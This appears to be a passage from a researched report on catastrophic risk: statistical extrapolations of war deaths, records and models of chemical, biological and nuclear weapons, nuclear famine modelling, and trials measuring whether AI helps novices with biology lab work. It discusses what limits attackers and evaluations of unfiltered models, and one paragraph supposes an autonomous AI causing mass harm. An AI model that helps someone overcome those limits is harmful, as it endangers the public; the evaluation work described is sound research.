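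The last row of the table is impossible. The formula has no population limit, so it assigns a positive probability to wars that kill more people than were alive in 2015. Those wars account for over a quarter of the probability of a war killing more than one billion. Adding a population cap while keeping the same parameters hardly changes the chance of a billion deaths, but it cuts the chance of more than 7.1 billion from 0.041% to 0.016%. The capped version still implies that about one conflict in 6,400 would kill more than 98% of humanity. It includes no other obstacle, such as the difficulty of reaching remote islands and people in hiding, and a list of past wars contains no information about how hard that would be.

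The fit is also questionable at the top of the range covered by real wars. It implies about three conflicts of 73 million deaths or more, and the data contain one. Chance could easily explain the difference, but so could the smaller populations of the past. Humanity numbered about 240 million at the time of the An Lushan rebellion, so no war of that period could have killed a billion people. The shape parameter is also uncertain, and moving it by one standard error in either direction, with the scale fixed, changes the chance of a billion deaths from 0.15% to 0.09% or 0.24%.

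All these figures are chances per conflict. Converting them to chances per century requires the rate of conflicts, which is uncertain because many old wars went unrecorded. The 331 conflicts over 2,015 years average about 16 a century, which implies a 2.5% chance per century of a war with more than a billion deaths. But 504 of the full 565 conflicts took place after 1500. If the same proportion holds for the 331 larger ones, the rate since 1500 is about 57 a century and the chance rises to roughly 8%.

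Other researchers' extrapolations also give high probabilities. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, which had about 16.6 million. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimated a chance of about 13% per century of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of humanity, according to Ohio State University's Mershon Center. The magazine Nautilus reports that Clauset calculated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, and a 5% chance of one within 400 years. He told the magazine that no one should use such numbers as predictions.

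### A power law for human extinction

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extend the same reasoning to extinction by biological weapons. They call their model a "naive power law extrapolation" and offer it as an order-of-magnitude guess.

For terrorism, they take an exponent of 0.5 from earlier research on attacks with chemical and biological weapons. An attack that kills ten times as many people is then about a third as likely, and the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion is (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 14 in a million. They assume that there is one attack a year and that 10% of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, for instance through the breakdown of society. Multiplying these gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year.

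For war, the exponent is 0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. The estimate assumes that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for 10% of wars that large, and that 10% of those would end in extinction. The annual probability of extinction from biological warfare is therefore 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 5 in 10 million.

The two 10% figures are guesses. A less visible problem is that both calculations start the power-law curve at a single death. Millett and Snyder-Beattie support their rate of one bioterrorism incident a year by citing 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, but only one of those killed anyone. If the curve applies only to attacks that kill, the estimate for terrorism falls by a factor of about 40, to roughly 3 in 100 million. The estimate for biological warfare, by contrast, is probably too low. The wars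 in Clauset's similar list all have at least 1,000 battle deaths. Starting the curve there makes a war with 5 billion deaths 17 times more likely, which raises the estimate to about 9 in a million a year.

With these two changes, war becomes a far larger source of extinction risk than terrorism, the opposite of the published ranking. The correction is rough because it extrapolates to 5 billion deaths, almost 70 times the toll of the Second World War. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's more robust result is that, with exponents this small, rare catastrophes account for most of the expected deaths, so a person is more likely to die in one enormous attack than in one of the many small ones.

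### The dispute over declining violence

All these extrapolations would overstate the danger if people had become less warlike. Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that most kinds of violence had declined, and he gave a chapter to the "long peace", the absence of wars between great powers since 1945. Nassim Taleb replied in a 2012 essay that the long peace was a statistical illusion (ProSocial World (2012) covered the exchange). Almost any period will look peaceful if it begins just after the deadliest war on record, and Taleb later described the drop after 1945 as an "optical illusion after a large deviation" (Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*).

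Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have come about 93 years apart on average. The gaps vary so much that several quiet decades are weak evidence that such wars have become less frequent. Since 1500, the timing of large wars has been consistent with a Poisson process, in which the chance of a new war is the same every year regardless of how long ago the last one was.

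Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, objected that his book described the past and never ruled out another huge war. He also had evidence beyond the dates and sizes of wars, such as less conscription, lower military spending as a share of the economy, and the near disappearance of territorial conquest. He thought that some wars, including a Russian invasion of Europe, were probably less likely than in earlier centuries. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against that judgment.

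Spagat thought Cirillo and Taleb's test could easily have missed a change after 1945. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 250 times in 500 tosses, then becomes biased and lands heads 35 times in the next 50. A test on all 550 tosses will not reveal the bias, because the fair tosses far outnumber the biased ones, but a test on the last 50 alone will. He also complained that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to share their data.

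Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, looked for a change after the Second World War. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter of his list. Large wars began about every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939, and about every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated histories in which nothing had changed, keeping the dates of the 95 wars but drawing their sizes at random from the whole record. About 62% of the simulations contained a 64-year stretch with as few large wars as the long peace. He concluded that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a trend. Braumoeller, who was looking only for wars on the scale of the two world wars, said in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* that another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without one.

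Spagat points out that the same data can't rule out a steady decline in the danger, because large wars are too rare for the test to distinguish a decline from a constant risk. Statisticians at the University of Oslo analysed Clauset's data and reached partly different conclusions. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) found that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 also follow a power law, which casts doubt on the assumption of a constant rate, at least for individual pairs of countries. If very long gaps are common, a long peace is even weaker evidence that war has become less likely.

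Pinker and Taleb disagree less than their tone suggests. Pinker accepts that the chance of war may have fallen while the damage from the worst imaginable war has grown. Taleb is mostly concerned with that worst war. If war deaths are fat-tailed, such a war contributes so much to expected deaths that the expected toll could rise even as wars became rarer.

### Whether the method carries over to AI

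Each of these extrapolations assumes that the process that produced past wars will also produce future ones. AI might change how often wars start, how far they escalate, or what makes them stop.

The best reason to trust the method anyway is that earlier technologies seem to have barely changed the pattern of wars. Between 1823 and 2003, armies acquired machine guns, aircraft and nuclear missiles, and the number of states and people grew enormously. Yet Clauset found the sizes and timing of wars consistent with a single unchanging process, and he called this a "profound mystery". The pattern might therefore also hold when states use AI as a tool.

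But a test that misses a peace of several decades would also miss a more dangerous period. From 1914 to 1939, ten large wars began in Clauset's data, nearly three times the average rate for the whole period. A stretch at least that violent appeared in about 11% of his simulations, which assumed no change in the underlying risk of war. AI could therefore nearly triple the rate of large wars for a generation, and statisticians still couldn't rule out chance. A fatter tail would be just as hard to detect. Shifting Cirillo and Taleb's shape parameter by one standard error raises the chance of a billion deaths by more than half, and two thousand years of data can't rule out a shift that small.

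The apparent stability may also come from states leaving most of their nuclear weapons unused. The data cover the decades in which states built large nuclear arsenals, but include only one war in which anyone used a nuclear weapon. A curve fitted to those wars is weak evidence about a war in which both sides fire most of their arsenals. Clauset doubts that the pattern extends far into the past. Under his model, a war that killed a billion people should have been fairly likely at some point in the long history of humanity. None occurred, so he infers that war must once have followed different rules. Part of the explanation is that for most of history fewer than a billion people were alive. Cirillo and Taleb add that a war in ancient Italy could not have reached Australia, whereas a war today could spread worldwide.

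For small groups, Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that models based on past attacks miss what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced biological weapons much easier to build. In their formula, AI could raise the estimated risk in two ways. Doubling the number of attacks would double the risk. Making attackers more capable could also lower the exponent, and a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the chance of more than 5 billion deaths about ninefold. Data on past attacks can't be used to estimate how much AI would change the number of attacks or the exponent.

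The statistics are most useful as a baseline for the risk of people misusing AI. Human warfare without AI has some chance of killing a billion people, perhaps a few per cent per century on these fits, and an estimate of the risk AI adds should start from that figure rather than from zero. The statistics cannot show whether AI's worst case is larger than war's, because under the capped model a war could already kill almost everyone.

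Every war in the data had human leaders, who needed soldiers and usually wanted something from the people they left alive. An AI that acted on its own would add a separate source of risk, with its own distribution of harm, and the data contain no examples of it. Two thousand years of war between humans therefore cannot bound how often such harm would occur or what share of humanity it would kill.

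## Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons: records of use and modelled effects

Most of the people in those war statistics died from conventional weapons, hunger or disease. Outside the Nazi gas chambers, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have probably killed fewer than a million people. Modelled death tolls are far higher, up to several billion for a nuclear war. The reason for the gap differs by type of weapon. A chemical weapon kills only the people its poison reaches. A contagious disease can spread beyond the people first exposed, but hardly anyone has managed, or chosen, to use one on a large scale. For decades, the nuclear powers have had the means to kill hundreds of millions of people but have refrained from doing so.

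### Chemical weapons

Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured around a million more. The armies released over 100,000 tonnes of chemicals, more than a tonne for each death. Gas still accounted for only about 0.6% of the war's 15 million deaths, partly because soldiers soon had masks.

The deadliest chemical attack on civilians was probably Iraq's bombing of the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988, which killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The US government put the deaths at 1,429, while other estimates run from about 280 to more than 1,700. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13. In the Rwandan genocide, killers armed mostly with machetes, clubs and guns killed roughly as many people each day for 100 days as died at Halabja.

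A chemical agent doesn't multiply after release, so an attacker has to supply a harmful dose for every victim, and the chemical thins out and breaks down in the open. Killing twice as many people therefore takes roughly twice as much of it, and usually more, because an attacker tends to choose the most vulnerable target first. Killing 10% of humanity, the threshold for a catastrophe, would take about 160,000 attacks as deadly as Halabja. No group could do that, and a state with the means to try would have easier ways to kill that many people.

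The deadliest use of poison gas in history, in the Nazi death camps, depended much more on the state's ability to round up and confine people than on the chemistry. The worst case for chemicals therefore depends on the killers' control over their victims as well as on the poison. But a regime with that much control could also shoot or starve its victims, as the Nazis did.

### Biological weapons that do not spread

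Millett and Snyder-Beattie found that at least one government had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the twentieth century, but they counted only 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or may have used such weapons. That implies about a 20% chance of biological warfare in any year. They halved this estimate because many of the cases took place during wars between great powers, which are rare.

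The best records of biological weapons use concern Japanese attacks on Chinese towns before and during the Second World War. The attacks caused a mean of 330 casualties each, though this figure may include people who fell ill and recovered. The worst attack by far set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

Later incidents were smaller. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Because this was an accident, it is weak evidence of what a deliberate attack would do. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died.

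Anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so the number of deaths depends on how many people the original release reaches, as with a chemical weapon. A much smaller amount of anthrax than sarin can kill, so a capable state could probably reach far more people with it. But plague, which Japan used in China, can keep spreading after the attack. This is presumably why a single outbreak there could kill about 90 times as many people as the average attack harmed.

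### How contagion changes the worst case

Suppose that each person who catches a disease passes it to two others. One case becomes two, then four, and after 30 rounds of infection the latest round alone would include more than a billion people. The growth slows before then because the disease runs out of people who can still catch it. In the simplest standard model of an epidemic, the share of the population that eventually falls ill, z, satisfies

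z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where R is the number of people each case infects at the start, before anyone is immune. If R is 2, about 80% of people catch the disease, and if R is 1.5, about 58% do.

The number of people infected at the start does not appear in the equation. As long as that number is small compared with the whole population, it affects how soon the epidemic peaks but barely changes how many people die. With R at 2, an attack that infects 10,000 people starts about ten rounds of transmission ahead of one that infects ten, but both eventually reach roughly the same total. By contrast, a chemical attack with a thousand times as many initial victims would cause about a thousand times as many deaths.

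The model leaves out vaccines, quarantine and people's tendency to stay at home when others are dying, all of which can lower R or stop an epidemic early. Most outbreaks of dangerous diseases never become pandemics. The amount of a contagious agent released doesn't limit how many people it can kill, but the death toll may still be small.

Natural pandemics give an idea of how many people a disease can kill. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people, or nearly 3% of the people then alive. The Second World War killed a similar share, which would be about 220 million people at today's population. Fifty million deaths over two years is about 68,000 a day, twice the average rate of the Second World War. They suggest that smallpox may have killed ten times as many people over the twentieth century as the 1918 influenza did. If so, smallpox killed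 almost twice as many people as governments did by Rummel's highest estimate of democide.

Diseases brought by Europeans did even more damage to some Native American peoples. The Massachusett lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog 95% and the Western Abenaki 98%. These small populations faced several new diseases at once and had no immunity to any of them, and war and displacement probably added to the losses. The losses are good evidence that disease can destroy almost an entire community, but weaker evidence about what one disease could do to eight billion people with different immune histories, many of whom have access to modern medicine.

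No known disease combines the worst features of all the others. Untreated rabies is nearly always fatal, but people almost never catch it from each other. The 1918 influenza reached nearly every human community but killed only a small minority of those infected. A germ that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, so evolution may select against being both very deadly and very contagious. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that engineering could overcome this trade-off, and they note that the Soviet weapons programme developed agents that were more virulent and harder to treat.

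The modelled worst cases would kill far more people than any recorded attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an assessment of research on dangerous pathogens by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which found that an escaped influenza virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Others have suggested that some viruses modified by researchers could kill up to a billion. That rough upper figure depends on how far a modified virus would spread outside the laboratory, which nobody has observed.

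To estimate the yearly chance of such a pandemic, they started from Gryphon's figure of 0.002% to 0.1% for one caused by an accident in American research. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research. This gave a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%. Combined with Gryphon's range of deaths, that comes to between 640 and 640,000 expected deaths a year. A thousandfold range is not much use as a forecast, but even the low end is higher than the average yearly toll from bioterrorism, which has killed very few people.

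The gap between recorded and modelled effects has at least two causes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged that terrorists have so far lacked the ability to build such a weapon. States had more ability, but a contagious weapon could easily spread back to the country that released it, and a pandemic is of little use to a government that wants to win a war. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had tried to develop a weapon that would threaten humanity's existence, though they thought deterrence might tempt a government to build one.

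### Nuclear war and famine

The bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed roughly 100,000 people each. Nine states now hold roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026), an article in the magazine Physics Today. In a 2022 model by the climate scientists Robock and Xia and their colleagues, far more people die of hunger after a nuclear war than in the explosions.

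The modelling starts with an assumed nuclear war and the amount of soot it produces. Burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out and it blocks sunlight for years. A climate model calculates how much colder, darker and drier the world becomes, and crop and fishery models use those results to estimate how much food is lost. In the largest war modelled, the temperature over farmland falls by almost 15°C at its lowest point.

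The last step of the model estimates how many people starve. In this scenario, stored food runs out in the first year, international trade stops, and people eat half of the grain that farmers now feed to livestock. Each country gives a survival ration of 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many of its people as it can, and the model counts everyone else as starved by the end of the second year. The weapons in the first row of the table are about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

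| War | Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
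| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The model uses the 2010 population, so 5.3 billion is about 80% of everyone then alive. Robock and colleagues now estimate about 6 billion for the largest war, using somewhat different assumptions about food waste and rations.

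The death estimates for the smaller wars depend heavily on the assumption that trade stops. Even without war or cooling, the model implies that a halt in trade would leave about 5% of people, or some 350 million, with no food from their own country. That is more than the 255 million in the first row, where people can eat some of the animal feed. If the world divided its food evenly, everyone would have enough after the smallest war, and even after the fifth war in the table if people also ate all the animal feed and wasted nothing. That much cooperation is very unlikely after a nuclear war, but the 2.5 billion deaths in the fifth case would result partly from political decisions not to share food.

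In the largest modelled war, the world's food supply falls by more than three quarters, and no way of sharing what is left would feed everyone. The assumption about trade matters less than in the smaller wars, and the amount of soot matters more.

The model also omits factors that could change the result in either direction. It leaves out cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and foods such as seaweed that need little sunlight, as well as the loss of fuel, fertiliser, seeds and workers, the effects of fallout, and damage to the ozone layer. Robock and colleagues think that, on balance, the estimates are too low. That may be right for the countries under attack, whose industry would be in ruins, but it is less clear for countries far from the fighting, which would have strong reasons to find new sources of food.

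### The dispute over soot

The most serious objection concerns the amount of soot, the first number in the chain. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two groups that used the same climate model to study the same war, in which each side uses 50 bombs of 15 kilotons. One group, from Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, found the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years. The other group, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, found a small effect lasting a few years (*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, 2018).

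The university group assumed that the fires would put 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, and in its model 60% to 70% of that reached the stratosphere within weeks. The Los Alamos group simulated the fires and got 3.7 million tonnes, but most of the soot stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78% of it within two months. When the Los Alamos group ran the climate model with the university group's soot, the effects were much larger and lasted a decade or longer. So the two groups mostly agree about what soot would do high in the atmosphere, but disagree about whether it would get there.

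That depends largely on whether a city would burn in a firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising air. The atomic bombs caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki, probably because of Nagasaki's hills. By one standard rule, a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre. The Los Alamos group modelled a suburb of Atlanta, for which it had good data. Robock and other critics calculated that the suburb had only 0.14 grams per square centimetre in the area hit by the bomb and 0.91 across the whole simulated area, far less than any of the Indian and Pakistani cities in their own study. They also objected that Los Alamos had assumed dry, stable air, which leaves out the storm clouds that can carry smoke upwards, and had simulated only 40 minutes of fire. Firestorms in the Second World War burned for hours.

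The Los Alamos researchers made some of their choices because they thought that Indian and Pakistani cities were mainly concrete, and that the blast would bury much of the fuel under rubble, where it would smoulder for lack of oxygen. In reply to their critics, they ran new simulations with much more fuel, including one that met the firestorm threshold.

A later study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modelled individual fire plumes in the same war and fed the soot into a climate model. The news site ZME Science reports that simulated fires in suburbs had little or no effect on the climate, while those in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1°C to 1.5°C. Both sides could therefore be roughly right about the kind of place they modelled, and the climate effect of a real war would depend on what the bombs hit.

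Work with other climate models supports what the two sides agree on. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 simulation of a small nuclear war in eastern Europe. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia, and the disruption lasted about six years.

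Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that since the 1980s scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in a strategy that treats a nuclear first strike as usable, which would make little sense if the smoke starved the attacker too. Opponents of nuclear weapons have an interest in finding severe cooling. Neither motive is evidence about how much fuel there is in a city such as Karachi, but either is a reason to check the assumptions closely.

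The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, did not endorse any of the competing estimates. Its committee did no modelling of its own. It found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the famine, and is greatest for the fires and for how people would respond. It also noted that some earlier studies had assumed that countries would use their entire arsenals, when about half was more likely. The committee's own scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the scenario estimated to kill 5.3 billion people. A United Nations panel is due to publish another study in 2027.

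If the largest war in the table put a third as much soot into the stratosphere as modelled, the famine would be roughly like the one in the fifth row and kill about 2.5 billion people. With a tenth as much soot, it would be close to the second row, at about 900 million deaths. Both tolls are still several times that of any war in history.

The estimates of direct deaths do not depend on the famine model. The 360 million direct deaths in the largest war come to about 82,000 per weapon, slightly fewer than each of the 1945 bombs killed, so the estimate does not seem inflated. If the war used 2,000 warheads against cities and deaths fell in proportion, about 160 million people would die. That is more than twice the middle estimate for the Second World War, and it could happen within days. It would be about 2% of humanity, compared with 3% in that war, so a nuclear war without famine might not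 be worse by this measure.

### What held attackers back

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that hoped to end the world, spent years trying to make weapons of mass destruction. It had thousands of followers, some with scientific training, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Besides the Tokyo attack, it released sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and killed eight people. Its biological programme seems to have killed nobody. *From pandemics to preparedness* (Okon, Ugwu and colleagues, 2025) lists Aum among the terrorists behind five to seven failed attempts to use botulinum toxin.

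The cult had the intent and the money. A lack of basic scientific knowledge was probably not its main obstacle either, since its trained chemists managed to make sarin. They made the batch for the Tokyo attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid, and it was impure. For its biological weapons, the cult had at least one wrong material, an anthrax strain used in animal vaccines, and apparently lacked the skill to notice or correct the problem.

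Aum would certainly have killed more people in the subway if it had been more competent, but it could not have ended the world with sarin. For that, it would have needed a contagious agent, and it never came close to having one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention another group with a similar aim, R.I.S.E., which wanted to use biological weapons to destroy most of humanity and protect nature.

The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before any trial and a later scientific review questioned how conclusive the laboratory evidence was. If the FBI was right, the only person to carry out a fatal attack in four decades of recorded bioterrorism was a specialist with years of practice and access to the material. He had what Aum lacked, but as far as anyone can tell he did not want mass death. Someone with both the motive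 and the ability to kill on that scale would be much more dangerous than he or Aum was, and part of the worry about AI is that it could make such people more common.

How much AI could help an attacker depends on what holds the attacker back. Lack of knowledge is the most obvious limit that AI could ease, because chatbots can explain things, but for a group like Aum, missing textbook facts may have been the smallest obstacle. AI's effect on practical skill is harder to judge. A model that could spot mistakes might replace some of the experience that Aum's scientists lacked, but it could not do their laboratory work. Experiments with volunteers are the best way to find out how much it helps.

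Organisation also mattered, because a plot that needs dozens of people is likely to leak. The police were already closing in on Aum when it attacked. If AI let a few people do the work of many, there would be fewer people who could inform on the others. Obtaining materials is probably the obstacle that AI reduces least, particularly for nuclear weapons, since no software can supply enriched uranium. However, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) warns that AI could help people get round export controls and hide what they are doing.

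They also argue that AI companies focus too much on lone terrorists using a virus and too little on states, organised groups and chemical attacks. The technical steps for a chemical weapon are very different from those for a virus, so testing whether a model helps with one reveals little about whether it helps with the other. The criticism is fair about likelihood, since chemical attacks are probably more likely than biological ones, but a contagious disease could do far more harm in the worst case.

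None of these limits applies to the nuclear powers. They already have the knowledge, skilled staff, organisation and warheads, and some mixture of deterrence, restraint and luck has prevented a nuclear war since 1945. AI could matter here by affecting how quickly leaders have to decide, how far they trust a warning of attack, or who can give an order to fire.

Before AI could help, people had already built weapons that could, in the worst case, kill far more people than any past atrocity. A nuclear war could do this even without causing a famine, and with a famine it could kill billions. The evidence for contagious agents is weaker, since the figure of a billion deaths is a suggestion about modified viruses that nobody has released. AI could therefore make such an event more likely without making it larger. Existing nuclear arsenals already allow for most of the damage anyone can plausibly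 model. There is more room for AI to make a biological attack deadlier as well as more likely, if it helped someone combine traits that no natural disease has together.

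## Experiments on whether AI helps people prepare mass-casualty attacks

Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much AI helps people gain the knowledge and skill that chemical and biological weapons require. One group of volunteers uses an AI system, while a comparison group uses only existing tools, usually the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, and the difference between their results is the estimate of uplift. In the best trials, researchers assign volunteers to the groups at random so that the more able ones don't all end up in the same group.

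Volunteers can't build real weapons, so every trial uses a substitute. In some trials, volunteers write plans or answer questions, and specialists grade their work. These trials can cover most of the steps to an attack, but they don't test whether the plans would work. In other trials, volunteers do laboratory work with harmless materials, which tests practical skill but only on a few steps.

### Plans and test questions

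The American research organisation RAND published an early trial of attack planning in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and the models it used dated from the summer of 2023.

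Later trials of written tasks found that AI helped more. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The success rate rises by less than the odds do. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 34% with AI.

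*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

One test measures how well people and AI models can work out what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices with AI and 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. Newer models may account for part of the gap between the novices and the models working alone. But the novices probably also lost some points in using the AI, because a novice may ask the wrong question or reject a correct answer. A model's own score therefore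 can't be used as a measure of uplift.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

By early 2025, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities. Nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner do laboratory work. The largest attempt to find out is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the non-profit Active Site.

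The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These versions lacked the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than how well their safeguards worked.

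The tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. After an exercise in measuring liquids, participants tried a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. A final task was to measure genetic material. Participants received objectives but no instructions and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

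Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant either. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

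Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, though they had not planned this analysis in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives about an 86% chance that AI helps at all.

The participants' experience suggests why the effect was not larger. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

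### What the null result leaves open

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if a large effect means that many novices would succeed. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 40.4% of the AI group, or about 31 people, would complete the core sequence, but only four did.

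The trial can't exclude a smaller effect that would still matter. For the core sequence, the 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by about three quarters, raised it to about 2.6 times, or had any effect in between. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Doubling a 5% success rate would still leave most novices failing, but it would double the number of successful attackers if nothing else changed.

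The figure of 1.42 applies to a single task. If a project needed three separate successes and AI made each one 1.42 times as likely, the whole project would become 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The trial shows no sign of gains building up in this way. The pooled model's estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, and the raw count slightly favoured the internet group. Still, an attack takes many more steps than the trial included, so AI could increase the chance of a successful attack by more than the upper limit for one task.

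The participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy equipment, obtain restricted materials or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues had simplified some of the tasks. The participants had only eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker might take years. They were also novices, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology might gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better.

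### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics of AI-assisted bioterrorism often appeal to *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have existed for decades, and that biologists learn in much the same way as plumbers or surgeons, by failing repeatedly under a mentor. Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological weapons programme.

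Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this barrier is falsely reassuring. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist, evidently Anders Breivik, who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His bomb killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged their guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

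The Norwegian case shows that a person can do difficult chemistry without a teacher, but estimating how often such people succeed would require counting those who tried and failed. Aum is at least one such failure, despite having far greater resources. Chemistry is also an imperfect guide to biology. Olvera points out that a trace of contamination seldom matters in chemistry, whereas a single stray bacterium can multiply until it takes over a culture. And although Breivik's bomb worked, it killed far fewer people than the 69 he shot dead the same day.

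The case is also weak evidence that AI adds to the risk, because Breivik prepared his attack more than a decade before today's chatbots. If written guidance was enough for him, the danger already existed without AI, and AI would add to it only by making the guidance easier to find, follow or correct.

Hong and colleagues' internet group is better evidence for Brent and McKelvey's general point. Its 76 members had written and filmed guidance but no teacher. More than half learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only five completed the core sequence, so there was still a barrier.

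In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, help explain this pattern by separating hand skills from expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. They also claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. That claim is important but hard to test in public, because a full demonstration would amount to a set of instructions.

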